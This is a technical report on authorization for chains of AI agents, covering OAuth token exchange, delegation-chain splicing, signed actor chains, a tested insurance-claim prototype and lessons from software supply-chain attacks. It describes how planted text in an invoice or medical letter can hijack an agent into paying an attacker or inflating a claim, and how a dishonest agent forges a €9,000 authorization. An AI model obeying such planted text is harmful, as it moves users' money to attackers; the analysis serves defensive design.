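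Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, propose a way to carry some of the context across. In an example from their July 2026 draft, an individual proposal, a company's mail service uses an outside firm to rate an incoming message for spam. The mail service sends its Transaction Token to the company's authorization server, which issues a separate signed grant containing only what the outside firm is allowed to know. The mail service then presents the grant to the outside firm's authorization server and receives an access token for the rating service.

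The two organisations must agree in advance to accept each other's grants, and they must also agree on how to match up users and which information may pass between them. Two agents connecting for the first time through A2A have no such agreement, so this method can't carry the user's context between them.

### What a compromised service can still do

Transaction Tokens don't prevent replay. Until a token expires, a compromised service that receives it can reuse it with any service in the domain that will accept it. Receivers can store transaction identifiers and reject repeats, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues concede that this isn't always feasible when several copies of a service run without shared memory.

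Work that starts inside the company, such as a nightly job, creates a bigger weakness. No user has just logged in, so there may be no access token to exchange. The draft lets a service request a Transaction Token for a user it chooses, based on a statement that the service has signed, or even an unsigned one. The token service must authenticate the requester and check that it is allowed such a token, but each company writes its own rules for this. A compromised service with broad permission to start transactions can still invent a request from a user, just as an intruder in Gmail could before Google introduced tickets. The tokens limit that power to fewer programs, but an AI assistant that sorts its user's mail overnight could well be one of them.

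The gateway is another weak point because it supplies the details of the order, and the token service may copy them without checking. A compromised gateway that holds a customer's genuine access token could request a token to buy 1,000 shares when the customer ordered 100.

The tokens also do not protect answers. They accompany calls down the chain, but the false error messages in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues travelled back up it.

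### An extension for agents

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft whose third revision appeared in October 2026, adds a field to transaction tokens that describes the agents a request has passed through. The field records which agent began the chain, which agent handled the request most recently, and how many agents have handled it so far. It can also include the lowest assurance level that the company has assigned to any of those agents.

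In Raut's example, an outside assistant with a low rating asks a company's billing system to do something for a user. The first token lists the assistant as both the originating and the latest agent, with a count of one. An internal billing agent requests a replacement token before it calls the next service. The replacement lists the billing agent as the latest, keeps the assistant as the originator, and raises the count to two. The assurance level stays low even if the company rates its billing agent highly. This prevents what Raut calls identity laundering, in which an untrusted agent gets a request accepted by sending it through a trusted one.

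A database could use the field to accept a request directly from a person but refuse the same request from a chain of agents. The token service can also stop runaway loops by capping the number of replacements. In a chain of three or more agents, though, the token doesn't name those in the middle, so an investigator has to find them in the token service's log. Tokens with nested actor claims, by contrast, can list every delegating agent.

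Tulshibagwale and colleagues want services to pass on the token they received, and warn that replacing it "potentially negates the primary purpose" of having one. But Raut's extension of their design has every agent routinely replace the token. If an agent does not replace it, the token contains an outdated record, and the count gives only the minimum number of agents involved.

None of the new fields would expose the hijacking in Dana's case. The payment agent would correctly learn that the coordinator began the chain, that the invoice agent came next, and that both have, say, a high rating. The rating comes from a company register that describes the agent as it was when deployed, so it doesn't fall when the agent opens an attacker's document.

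Prompt injection does shape one of Raut's rules. The draft divides an agent into the part that runs the model and the infrastructure that carries out the model's tool calls. Only the infrastructure may request tokens, and the model must never see a credential. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the model from accessing credentials. A hijacked model then can't reveal a key or skip the token request. But the infrastructure has to request a token for every call to a protected resource, including the payment the attacker wants. Raut requires the infrastructure to validate the model's output before using it in a token request, but doesn't specify how to tell the attacker's account number from the supplier's.

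### What attestation leaves out

Service meshes are a good model for agents only to the extent that you can predict how a program will behave from knowing which program is running. For a conventional service, you can predict a lot, because engineers have read and tested the code behind a given digest. If a payment service has no code for closing accounts, then barring a serious flaw, no request will make it close one.

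*Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026), a forerunner of the larger group's draft, compares attesting an agent to checking a person's identity when they open an account. It lists secure hardware, measurements of the software, records of its origin, information from the platform, and the operator's own assurances as possible evidence. All of this evidence concerns what the agent is and where it runs.

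An agent's next action also depends on what it has just read. Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as a loop in which each tool's result joins the context that the model uses to choose the next call. The attacker's text enters through a tool's result, after the agent has received its credential.

A company could expand the evidence to include digests of the model, the agent's standing instructions and its list of tools. This would detect a swapped model or edited instructions. But the digests are the same before and after the agent reads the invoice. Hourly renewal doesn't help either, because each check covers the same files.

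Conventional services have this problem too. SQL injection can make an attested program carry out an attacker's commands while its certificate remains valid, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues list software defects among the ways a service can be compromised. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. Engineers can repair an injection flaw in a service once they find it, then set SPIRE to give credentials only to the repaired version. If David C is right, they may never have a comparable repair for prompt injection. Attacking an agent also takes less skill than finding a flaw in a service, because anyone can send an invoice.

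### The case for building on it anyway

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still wants agents to have workload identities. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). A blog post in August drew on those responses.

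NIST's post *Back to the Future* argues that many of the problems with agents are old ones. People give agents their passwords. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. Agents run under a user's account with all of that user's permissions, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the user or the agent took an action. Much of the remedy is to give each agent a separate identity, short-lived credentials and narrow permissions, which SPIFFE and OAuth already support. The post concedes that these standards will have to evolve and that consumer agents are harder to handle, because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent.

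This argument is strongest against theft. In the Cline attack, someone used a stolen token to publish a malicious release. If the token had expired after an hour, the thief would have had only an hour to use it. The post has much less to offer on hijacking. It warns that agents may cause unexpected damage or search for stray credentials, but it doesn't discuss prompt injection. One reader objected in the comments that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

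Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, are more concerned about duplicated effort. They argue that an agent is a workload, and that inventing new identity systems for agents risks repeating old work and producing incompatible systems. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group will work on the text and does not imply approval. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, an individual draft from August, Carleton (2026) of Anthropic has already adapted the framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer.

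The best reason to start with identity is that other defences depend on it. A rule that the invoice agent may pay at most €500 is useless if any program can pose as the invoice agent. When someone notices a hijacking, the operator needs to cut off the hijacked agent without stopping the others. Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive a revocation notice to stop honouring stored tokens and decisions. They also require audit logs to record the agent and the user separately. Dana's log would then show that the invoice agent requested the transfer on her behalf, whereas in the story of Sam, whose assistant had no identity of its own, the log attributed the assistant's action to Sam.

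## Tokens that record who delegated to whom

When the payment agent logs the transfer from Dana's account, it can record that the invoice agent asked for it. It can record the coordinator's part only if the request carries the coordinator's name. The usual way to carry such names is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as a proposed standard in January 2020. An agent sends the token it received to an authorization server and gets a new one for its next call. The new token can list the agents that have already handled the task.

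### Subject, current actor and earlier actors

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways for a program to act for a user. With impersonation, the program's token names only the user, so a service that receives it can't tell the program from the user. This leads to logs like the one in Sam's story, where an agent's transfer appeared as hers. With delegation, the token names both the user and the program.

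Suppose the invoice agent wants to call the payment agent with a delegation token.

1. It already holds a token from the coordinator's call, which names Dana as the subject and the coordinator as the actor.
2. It sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which shows on whose behalf it is asking.
3. It adds a credential of its own as the "actor token", which shows who will act. It also specifies which service it wants to call and with what permissions.
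4. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and signs a new token.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1796470000,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the subject, Dana. The outer `act` object identifies the current actor, the invoice agent, and the `act` object nested inside it identifies the coordinator. A longer chain would have more nested objects, with the earliest actor innermost. The payment agent appears only in `aud`, as the audience, because it hasn't delegated anything yet.

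The actor token is optional. If the invoice agent leaves it out, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, which doesn't name the invoice agent as the actor. The exchange also leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one. If Dana's company discovers the hijacking and revokes the coordinator's token, the token made from it keeps working until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass on revocations.

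### Why earlier actors don't count

Jones and colleagues let the payment agent base its decision only on the token's top-level fields, such as Dana's name and the permissions, and on the current actor. Earlier actors, such as the coordinator, are "informational only", so a service may log their names but may not refuse a request because one of them is untrustworthy. Refusing requests on that basis would require another field, such as the one Raut's extension of Transaction Tokens uses to record the agent that began the chain.

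The standard barely explains the restriction, but the way tokens are issued suggests a reason. The payment agent checks only the signature of the server that issued the latest token. That server authenticated the invoice agent, but it copied the coordinator's name from the older token, which a different server may have issued. Neither agent signed the token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, warns that an earlier actor can appear in a reissued token without having been authenticated by the current server. The restriction limits access decisions to the parts of the token that the issuing server had reason to check.

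### Splicing two chains together

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya told the IETF's OAuth working group that a compromised agent could get an honest server to sign a false delegation history. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) starts from two legitimate chains. In one, Alice delegates to Agent X, which is compromised, and Agent X delegates to Agent Y. In the other, Bob delegates to Agent M, which delegates to Agent N.

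1. X keeps a token from Alice's task, which names Alice as the subject and X as the actor.
2. X obtains a credential belonging to N. It might find one in a shared log, or N might be working with X and hand one over.
3. X sends both to the authorization server, with Alice's token as the subject token and N's credential as the actor token.
4. The server checks the two signatures and finds them valid.
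5. The server signs a new token, which records that Alice delegated to X and X delegated to N.

N had permission to work only on Bob's task. Nobody forged a signature, and the server followed the standard, which doesn't require it to check that the two tokens belong to the same task.

In one of Chhaya's scenarios, a release manager handles a company's routine releases by delegating to a build agent, which delegates to an agent that can change only the test system. In an emergency, an on-call engineer delegates to an incident agent, which delegates to a rollback agent that can change the live system. The emergency route requires extra approvals. If an attacker splices a token so that it records the release manager delegating to the build agent and the build agent delegating to the rollback agent, a service that trusts the rollback agent might change the live system without those approvals.

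X already holds Alice's token, so splicing gives it more power only where a service treats N better than X. If N cooperates, the record isn't exactly false, since X has passed Alice's authority to N, though without permission. If X copied N's credential from a log, the record is false because N took no part. Chhaya found the problem by analysing the text of the standard with the help of two AI models, and reports no attack on a running server. Chhaya also cites a related 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, which did not involve splicing, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer's systems they came from.

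Chhaya argues that a false earlier actor can do harm, even though earlier actors are informational only, because companies use the information anyway. Auditors read it to find out who authorized an action, and automated policies check whether a human was involved or how many hops a request has made. The argument is stronger for audits than for policies, because an auditor can blame the wrong agent without breaking the standard's rule against granting access because of an earlier actor.

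The attack works even on an honest server, so trusting the server isn't enough to prevent it. It can also spread across organisations, because each server accepts the history in a token that the previous server signed, and no single server can see the whole chain.

### Proposed repairs and a reply

The standard already has an optional field, `may_act`, that limits who may act for a token's subject. If Alice's token listed only Y, the server could reject N. Chhaya wants servers to enforce such a limit, but points out that the check covers only the actor's identity, not how the credential reached the server. If the listed agent is compromised, the check still passes.

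Another proposal is to require that the intended recipient of each step be the actor in the next. Servers could also sign a separate receipt for every exchange, stating who delegated to whom, when and with what permissions. Companies that don't want to wait for a new standard can keep their own ledger of delegations and check incoming chains against it. Chhaya also suggests capping chains at three to five levels and treating any increase in permissions along the chain as a warning.

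A reply on the working group's mailing list agreed that the standard should tie the two tokens together, but doubted that a token could list every permitted actor in advance. An agent often learns only partway through a job which specialist it needs. Listing every candidate would make tokens very large and require the user to foresee the whole chain.

The reply proposed that the agent go back to the authorization server after finding a specialist. The server would check a condition, such as whether the specialist belongs to a highly trusted group, or ask the user through a notification. It would then issue a token meant only for that specialist. The proposal would build on the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), a draft for obtaining a user's consent when an agent tries to gain access. The reply also described a simpler test, in which the subject token's audience must match the identity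 in the actor token, and asked the group whether it would be enough.

The simpler test would stop the basic splice. Alice's token was meant for another agent, so the server would refuse to combine it with N's credential. X could still ask for a token meant for N, but the server would then have to decide whether to allow that delegation.

Dana's transfer would pass all of these checks. The invoice agent presented its own credential with a token meant for it, the coordinator had given it the job, and the chain in the payment agent's token was accurate.

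### Signing each step

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is an individual draft meant to let services rely on the delegation history. Its June 2026 version expires on 17 December. The draft adds two things to the token: a label showing which set of rules applies, and a random identifier that stays the same for the whole job. When the label is present, a service may use the earlier actors it can see to decide on access.

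The draft offers two kinds of evidence. In its declared profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. Each server adds the agent in front of it to the list and must not insert, remove or reorder anyone else. This works as long as no agent colludes with its own server. In the verified profiles, each agent also signs a statement about its own step, called a step proof. Here is how Dana's task would go under a verified profile:

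1. The coordinator asks the server to start a job. The server returns a job identifier, a random seed and the name it will use for Dana.
2. The coordinator signs a step proof that contains the identifier, the seed, Dana's name, the chain so far (only itself), the intended recipient and the time.
3. The server checks the proof and issues a token for calling the invoice agent.
4. The invoice agent checks that token and signs its own step proof. The chain now consists of the coordinator and the invoice agent, the recipient is the payment agent, and a digest of the earlier history replaces the seed.
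5. The server confirms that the coordinator's token was meant for the invoice agent, checks the new proof and issues a token for calling the payment agent.

Dana herself signs nothing. The server decides under its own rules whom to name as the subject.

The digest of the history is called a commitment. Let *p*ₙ be the step proof for hop *n*, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which computes a digest. Then the commitment after hop *n* is

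*c*ₙ = H(*w*, *c*ₙ₋₁, H(*p*ₙ))

where *c*₀ is the random seed and *w* stands for the job identifier, the server's name and a few labels. Anyone who altered the coordinator's proof *p*₁ would change *c*₁, and therefore *c*₂ and every later commitment. The server signs each commitment and puts the latest one in the token.

The proofs aren't sent with the token, so the payment agent can check the server's signature on the commitment but can't see the invoice agent's signature. An investigator can check the invoice agent's signature later if someone has kept the proof. Prasad and colleagues concede that the evidence is much weaker if nobody has.

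These rules make splicing considerably harder. Holding Alice's token is no longer enough, because the server must confirm that the agent exchanging the token was its intended recipient. Under a verified profile, a copied credential for N doesn't help much either, because X would also need N's private key to sign the step proof.

The chain can also cross into another company, which a Transaction Token can't do. The second company's server issues a local token with the same job identifier and commitment. If the first token restricts the target in a way that this server can't interpret, the server must either keep the restriction in force or refuse to issue the local token. The server may give Dana a different local name. The commitment doesn't prove that the two names belong to the same person, so an investigator has to rely on the server's records to link them.

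### How much of the chain to show

A complete chain can reveal more than a company wants its partners or its own departments to know. Prasad and colleagues therefore combine each kind of evidence with each of three disclosure modes, which gives six profiles.

| Mode | What the next service sees | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every agent or person that has acted | An emergency software fix, where each system checks that an engineer started it and two others approved it |
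| Subset | A selection made by the server, in the original order, or nothing | A company acquisition, where reviewers may not learn who else took part |
| Actor-only | The latest actor | A bank's payment pipeline, where each control needs to know only which control called it |

A service can't base a decision on an actor that is hidden from it. In actor-only mode, Dana's payment agent could identify the invoice agent as its caller but would have no information about the coordinator. Hiding actors also limits what an agent's signature can prove, because an agent signs only for the part of the chain disclosed to it.

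Even a full chain covers only one path. It doesn't show whether the invoice agent also used the coordinator's token to start other work. Servers may issue several tokens from the same earlier step, and under the draft, investigators have to piece the branches together from stored records.

### What the step proof covers

Prasad and colleagues state that a valid chain doesn't make the content of a request "safe, correct, or policy-conformant", and require recipients to check the content themselves. They also say that the draft doesn't completely prevent confused deputies.

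The invoice agent's step proof, for example, establishes which agent acted, for whom, towards which service and when, but it need not contain an amount or an account number. A company could add both to the description of the target, but the hijacked invoice agent would then sign a proof containing the attacker's account. That proof would be useful evidence after the theft, but would prevent it only if some other system compared the account with a trusted record of the supplier's account.

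The draft also has an optional acknowledgement, in which the recipient signs a statement that it accepted responsibility for the request. This could settle a dispute over whether the payment agent took on the job, but it doesn't show that the agent completed the job correctly or that Dana wanted it done.

### Recording limits and kinds of actor

An investigator may know that the coordinator delegated to the invoice agent without knowing what it allowed that agent to do. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of records to the token, one for each hop. Each record identifies the delegating agent, the agent that received the authority, the time and the permissions. It can also include a rule for a machine to enforce, and the draft's sample rule allows only an inventory check on item 123. Each hop must keep the previous hop's permissions or narrow them. The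 server signs every record, and the delegating agent can add its own signature. This is an individual draft from June 2026 and expires on 8 December unless renewed.

Liu and colleagues also let the server pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it, for instance when an agent delegates to another for the first time or when the operation is risky. The delegating agent writes the proposal that starts this process. If the invoice agent tried to delegate further, it could describe the attacker's payment as an ordinary one, and Dana would have to notice that the description was false.

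McGuinness's April 2026 draft, another individual proposal, has a more modest aim. It sets a common format for actors in three kinds of OAuth token, including Transaction Tokens, so that services from different vendors can read one another's tokens. Each entry contains the actor's name and the naming system it belongs to, and should state what kind of actor it is, such as a service or an AI agent. If the kind is missing, a service that treats AI agents more strictly than ordinary programs should apply its strictest suitable policy. The draft doesn't set rules for who may act for whom, and it leaves proof of earlier steps to companion documents. In one of these, also an IETF draft, each visible actor signs its own hop and its target, and a hash chain links the signatures, much as in the verified profiles.

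| Format | What it records about each hop | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original `act` field | The actor's identity | The server that issued the latest token |
| Actor profile | The actor's identity, naming system and kind | The server that issued the latest token |
| Actor chain, declared | The actor's identity, as far as disclosed | The server that issued the latest token |
| Actor chain, verified | The same, plus a digest of a proof that covers the intended recipient | The server, and each agent for its own step |
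| Delegation records | Both parties, the permissions and any further rule | The server for each record, and optionally the delegating agent |

### An insurance claim under attack

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a delegation record of their own and attacked it. Their prototype handles an invented insurance claim that passes through four parties over A2A:

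1. A reimbursement client starts the claim.
2. A patient agent writes a structured authorization, which sets the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action.
3. A hospital agent validates the claim and passes it on.
4. An insurance agent makes the final decision.

In all four, the path is known in advance. The structured authorization has separate fields that a program can check, which an ordinary A2A request lacks. The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before.

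| Configuration | What it adds | Median time for security processing | Size of the data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the basic A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the direct caller and the claim | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | A record of the authorization and the delegation path, which travels down the whole chain | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature by the sender on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

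The times come from one Windows computer and exclude network delay. One run in twenty of the full configuration took longer than about 13 milliseconds. Still, a language model usually needs far longer than that to write a reply, so the delay is no reason to avoid such checks.

The record in C2 contains a digest of the authorization, the list of participants, a validity period and a number that the insurance agent will accept only once. A message authentication code protects the record from tampering. A program makes the code by combining the record with a secret key, and another program checks it by repeating the calculation with the same key, so anyone who can check a code can also make one. In the prototype, every component that creates or checks these records has the same key.

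The signatures in C3 work differently because each participant has its own private key. A request signature shows that the hospital agent sent this message, while the C2 record shows what authority the agent claims to have inherited. Donno and colleagues demonstrate the need for both with replayed messages. An attacker can put a used authorization into a freshly signed request. The request passes the signature check, but the insurance agent rejects it because it has already seen the authorization's number.

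### Fourteen rejections out of fifteen

The prototype rejected 14 of the 15 attacks in the main test. It caught altered requests, extra participants, a changed destination, expired records, replays and an agent posing as another. Five of the rejections came from one check applied to five fields of the authorization, so the total makes the test look more varied than it was.

Donno and colleagues also ran the legitimate claim 100 times in each configuration and repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The prototype accepted all 400 legitimate runs and rejected all 500 attacks. They caution that these figures describe how fixed checks behave on fixed inputs and are not detection rates. A digest that fails to match in one run will fail in every repeat. None of the attacks planted text for an agent to read and follow.

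The attack that succeeded widened the permissions the patient agent had given the hospital agent by adding permission to approve reimbursements. The path check accepted the wider permissions because it compares only the order of the participants and the final destination. A complete check would also require each hop's permissions to be a subset of the previous hop's, as Liu and colleagues do.

This test covered only the path check. In the complete system, an outsider who widened the permission would invalidate the authentication code, and the insurance agent would reject the record. The gap matters when the attacker has the key to make a new code.

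### From €120 to €9,000

The researchers tested such an attacker separately. They made the hospital agent dishonest and gave it the keys the design already allows it to have, its own private key and the shared key. The patient agent had authorized at most €120.

1. The hospital agent changed the maximum to €9,000.
2. It computed a new digest of the authorization and put it in the record.
3. It added the usual entry showing that the hospital agent had passed the claim to the insurance agent, and computed a new authentication code with the shared key.
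4. It wrote a fresh description of itself as the caller and signed the new request with its own private key.

The request passed every check, including the insurance agent's checks on the claim. The authentication code proved that someone with the shared key had made the record, but it couldn't prove that the amount was still the one the patient agent had set.

In Lampson and colleagues' terms, the hospital agent was quoting the patient agent, and the insurance agent couldn't check the quotation. Better signatures fix this: if the patient agent signs the authorization with a private key that nobody else has, and the signature is passed along with it, the hospital agent can't produce a valid signature for €9,000. Donno and colleagues suggest this, along with signed statements at each hop and credentials that an intermediary can only narrow, such as macaroons. Prasad and colleagues' verified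 profiles already rule out the flaw by not allowing a shared secret to be the only basis for a step proof.

### Where better signatures stop helping

Even if the researchers made that repair, an attacker could move one hop upstream and target the patient agent. The client starts the claim, but the patient agent writes the authorization. If text planted in a medical letter hijacked the patient agent, the agent could set the maximum at €9,000 and sign it. The hospital and insurance agents would correctly verify that nobody had changed the amount since the patient agent signed it.

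The patient could sign the maximum instead, which would take that choice away from the agent. But a hijacked hospital agent could still overcharge up to that limit. If the treatment cost €80 and the patient had authorized up to €120, the agent could claim the full €120 without altering anything the patient signed.

A signature from Dana would leave a similar gap, because she could specify the sum but not the account number, which she was relying on the invoice agent to find.

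## What software supply-chain security shows about signed provenance

Software publishers face Dana's problem too. A publisher signs a finished program, but other people and machines supplied most of what went into it, and the signature covers their work whether or not the publisher has checked it. To address this, engineers have built signed records of a program's history, called provenance. Real attacks have since tested these records, which can't yet be said of most delegation records for agents.

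### From source to user

Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program, and keep it in a repository that stores each change as a commit. A build turns the source into files a computer can run, usually with a compiler that translates it into machine instructions. A registry, such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, then distributes the finished package. Many projects build and publish through an automated workflow that starts when someone adds a commit.

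Each step works on what the previous steps produced, so it inherits their faults. A build server that works correctly will still turn a malicious commit into a malicious package. Most programs also include other people's packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. Tens of thousands of packages depend on axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. When attackers released a malicious version, it reached several of those packages, according to reports cited by Google.

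### Thompson's compiler

A fault can enter software so early that inspecting the source will not reveal it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he put a back door into Unix, which he helped create.

1. He changed the source of the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a password he had chosen.
2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes into the new version.
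3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both changes from the source.

From then on, the tampered compiler turned its own clean source into another tampered compiler, which put the back door into every new login program. Someone could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

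Thompson's compiler backdoor consists of only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes how Cox got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix. Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the tampered compiler, and they noticed something odd only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

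Dana's payment agent is in much the same position as someone inspecting the login program's source.

### Code signing

With code signing, the publisher signs the finished program, and the user's computer checks the signature before installing the program. This check detects changes made to the file on a download site, but an attacker who alters the program before the publisher signs it can get a valid signature on the malicious version.

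Intruders tampered with SolarWinds' Orion software, which manages large computer networks, while the company was building it. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a program on the build server that waited for a build of Orion to begin, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Around 18,000 customers installed the tampered updates in 2020, although the intruders went on to exploit far fewer of those customers. The malicious code never entered the source repository, so reviewing the repository would not have exposed the attack.

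In 2023, one such attack led to another. An employee of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, had installed a trading program called X_TRADER on a personal computer. Attackers had tampered with the program, but it still had a valid signature from its maker, Trading Technologies. They used it to steal the employee's login for 3CX's network, reached the company's build servers, and put malicious code into its desktop app. 3CX then signed and shipped the app. Customers who checked 3CX's signature could not see that the attack had started at a different company.

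### Signing every step

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, set out to protect the whole chain by having each participant sign a record of its own step. Their system works like this:

1. The project's owner writes and signs a layout. It lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, the expected commands, and rules about which files each step may use or change.
2. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it. The record contains digests of the files that went in and came out, the command, and any error it reported.
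3. The user's installer checks the layout's signature and expiry date, then checks that every step has enough records signed with the right keys.
4. The installer compares the digests. If the layout says that the build must use a file from the release-tagging step, the digest of the file that went into the build has to match the digest of the one that came out of tagging.

An attacker who swaps a file between two steps causes a mismatch, and one who skips the tests leaves a record missing. The checks added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation on a laptop. But they help less against a swap during a step, as at SolarWinds, because the compromised build server records its own work.

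Torres-Arias and colleagues treat a participant that acts maliciously as equivalent to a stolen key, even if someone tricked it into doing so, as in the confused deputy problem. An attacker with one participant's key can fake that participant's test results, alter its output, or keep a file the participant should have deleted. The damage is limited to what later steps will accept from that step. An attacker with the owner's key can rewrite the layout and control everything. For sensitive steps, the layout can require several participants to do the same work separately and report identical results.

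The researchers checked three real deployments of in-toto against 30 attacks from 2010 to 2019. In 23 of the attacks, nobody had compromised a key, and all three deployments would have caught them. The deployment that never required more than one participant for a step would have missed five of the other seven, including the back door that attackers put into the cleanup tool CCleaner. The three deployments would have caught 83%, 90% and 100% of the attacks. The researchers judged this on paper, using what was publicly known or suspected about each attack.

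If the rules for a stolen key also apply to a hijacked agent, in-toto could stop Dana's invoice agent from doing another agent's job. But requesting payments is the invoice agent's own job, so its signed record of the €4,000 request would be valid. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *in-toto security self-assessment* explicitly excludes the security of individual steps from the project's goals.

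### How much to trust the build

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines for how well a project should protect its software. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
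| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At Level 2, a user relies on every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3, the user relies instead on the build platform to keep builds from affecting one another or accessing its signing keys. On GitHub, the largest code host, developers can currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

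### Public logs

Sigstore is a free service for signing software without long-lived keys. When a GitHub workflow builds a package, GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies it and its repository. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that lasts only minutes. The workflow signs the package's provenance under that certificate, and the signature goes into a public log called Rekor.

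The log is designed so that nobody can rewrite it without being detected. Its software combines the digests of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest represents the whole log. To prove that one of *n* entries is in the log, the operator needs to supply only about log₂ *n* digests, or 30 for a billion entries. If the operator changes an old entry, the final digest changes too, and anyone who kept an earlier copy of that digest can detect the change. An entry in the log proves that a record existed and that the public could see it, but not that the code in the package is safe.

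Projects can also use GitHub's token to publish on npm, which calls this trusted publishing. The project's owner tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package, so there is no stored publishing token to steal, as there was at Cline. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports on a flaw in this arrangement that affected packages with about 10 million downloads.

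### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for web developers. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. SLSA (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the repository's own privileges.
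2. That code put tampered files into a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time.
3. The project's real release workflow loaded the tampered files. They read its token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the malicious packages and sign their provenance.

The provenance correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the machine's operator, GitHub. Nobody could have distinguished it from the provenance of a genuine release.

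According to SLSA, the packages had only Level 2 provenance, the highest level npm's provenance reaches, and not Level 3 as several reports said. SLSA argues that Level 3 would have prevented this attack, because a Level 3 platform would have kept the tampered files out of the release workflow's cache. That is a fair defence of Level 3, but attackers soon showed that they could succeed without tampering with the build.

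In June, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to push malicious commits that bypassed code review. Red Hat's workflows built at least 32 packages from these commits and published them with valid provenance, according to Unit 42. Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages, so "the certificate was accurate," as Unit 42's researchers wrote. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) also traces the attack to a compromised account, and says that no release of the web console that uses the packages went out during the attack.

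In July, an attacker gained control of a bot account belonging to AsyncAPI, whose npm packages together had more than three million weekly downloads. The attacker pushed malicious commits, and the project's own workflows published five malicious package versions. Microsoft (2026) found that the provenance of these versions accurately identified the repositories, commits and workflows, "even though the triggering commits were unauthorized." Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, published in August, that also had valid provenance.

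*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company CloudSEK into a September attack on a package that runs an MCP server. An attacker with access to the maintainer's account changed three lines so that any new commit would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow to publish on its own. The second malicious release gave the attacker remote control of any computer that started the server, and it remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes. CloudSEK's researchers wrote that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." They found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation.

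A perfectly isolated build platform would not have helped in the Red Hat, AsyncAPI or MCP cases, because it would have built the attacker's commits exactly as written. Attackers also add provenance to malicious releases to make them less conspicuous. Datadog Security Labs found that source code released by TeamPCP, a group behind a series of these attacks, does this with Sigstore provenance.

### Following the record back

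Valid provenance made the AsyncAPI attack easier to investigate. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) traces one malicious version through its entry in Rekor, a public log. The entry recorded the exact commit and the number of the workflow run that published that version. The run had disappeared from GitHub, and the researchers think somebody deleted it, but the log entry remained.

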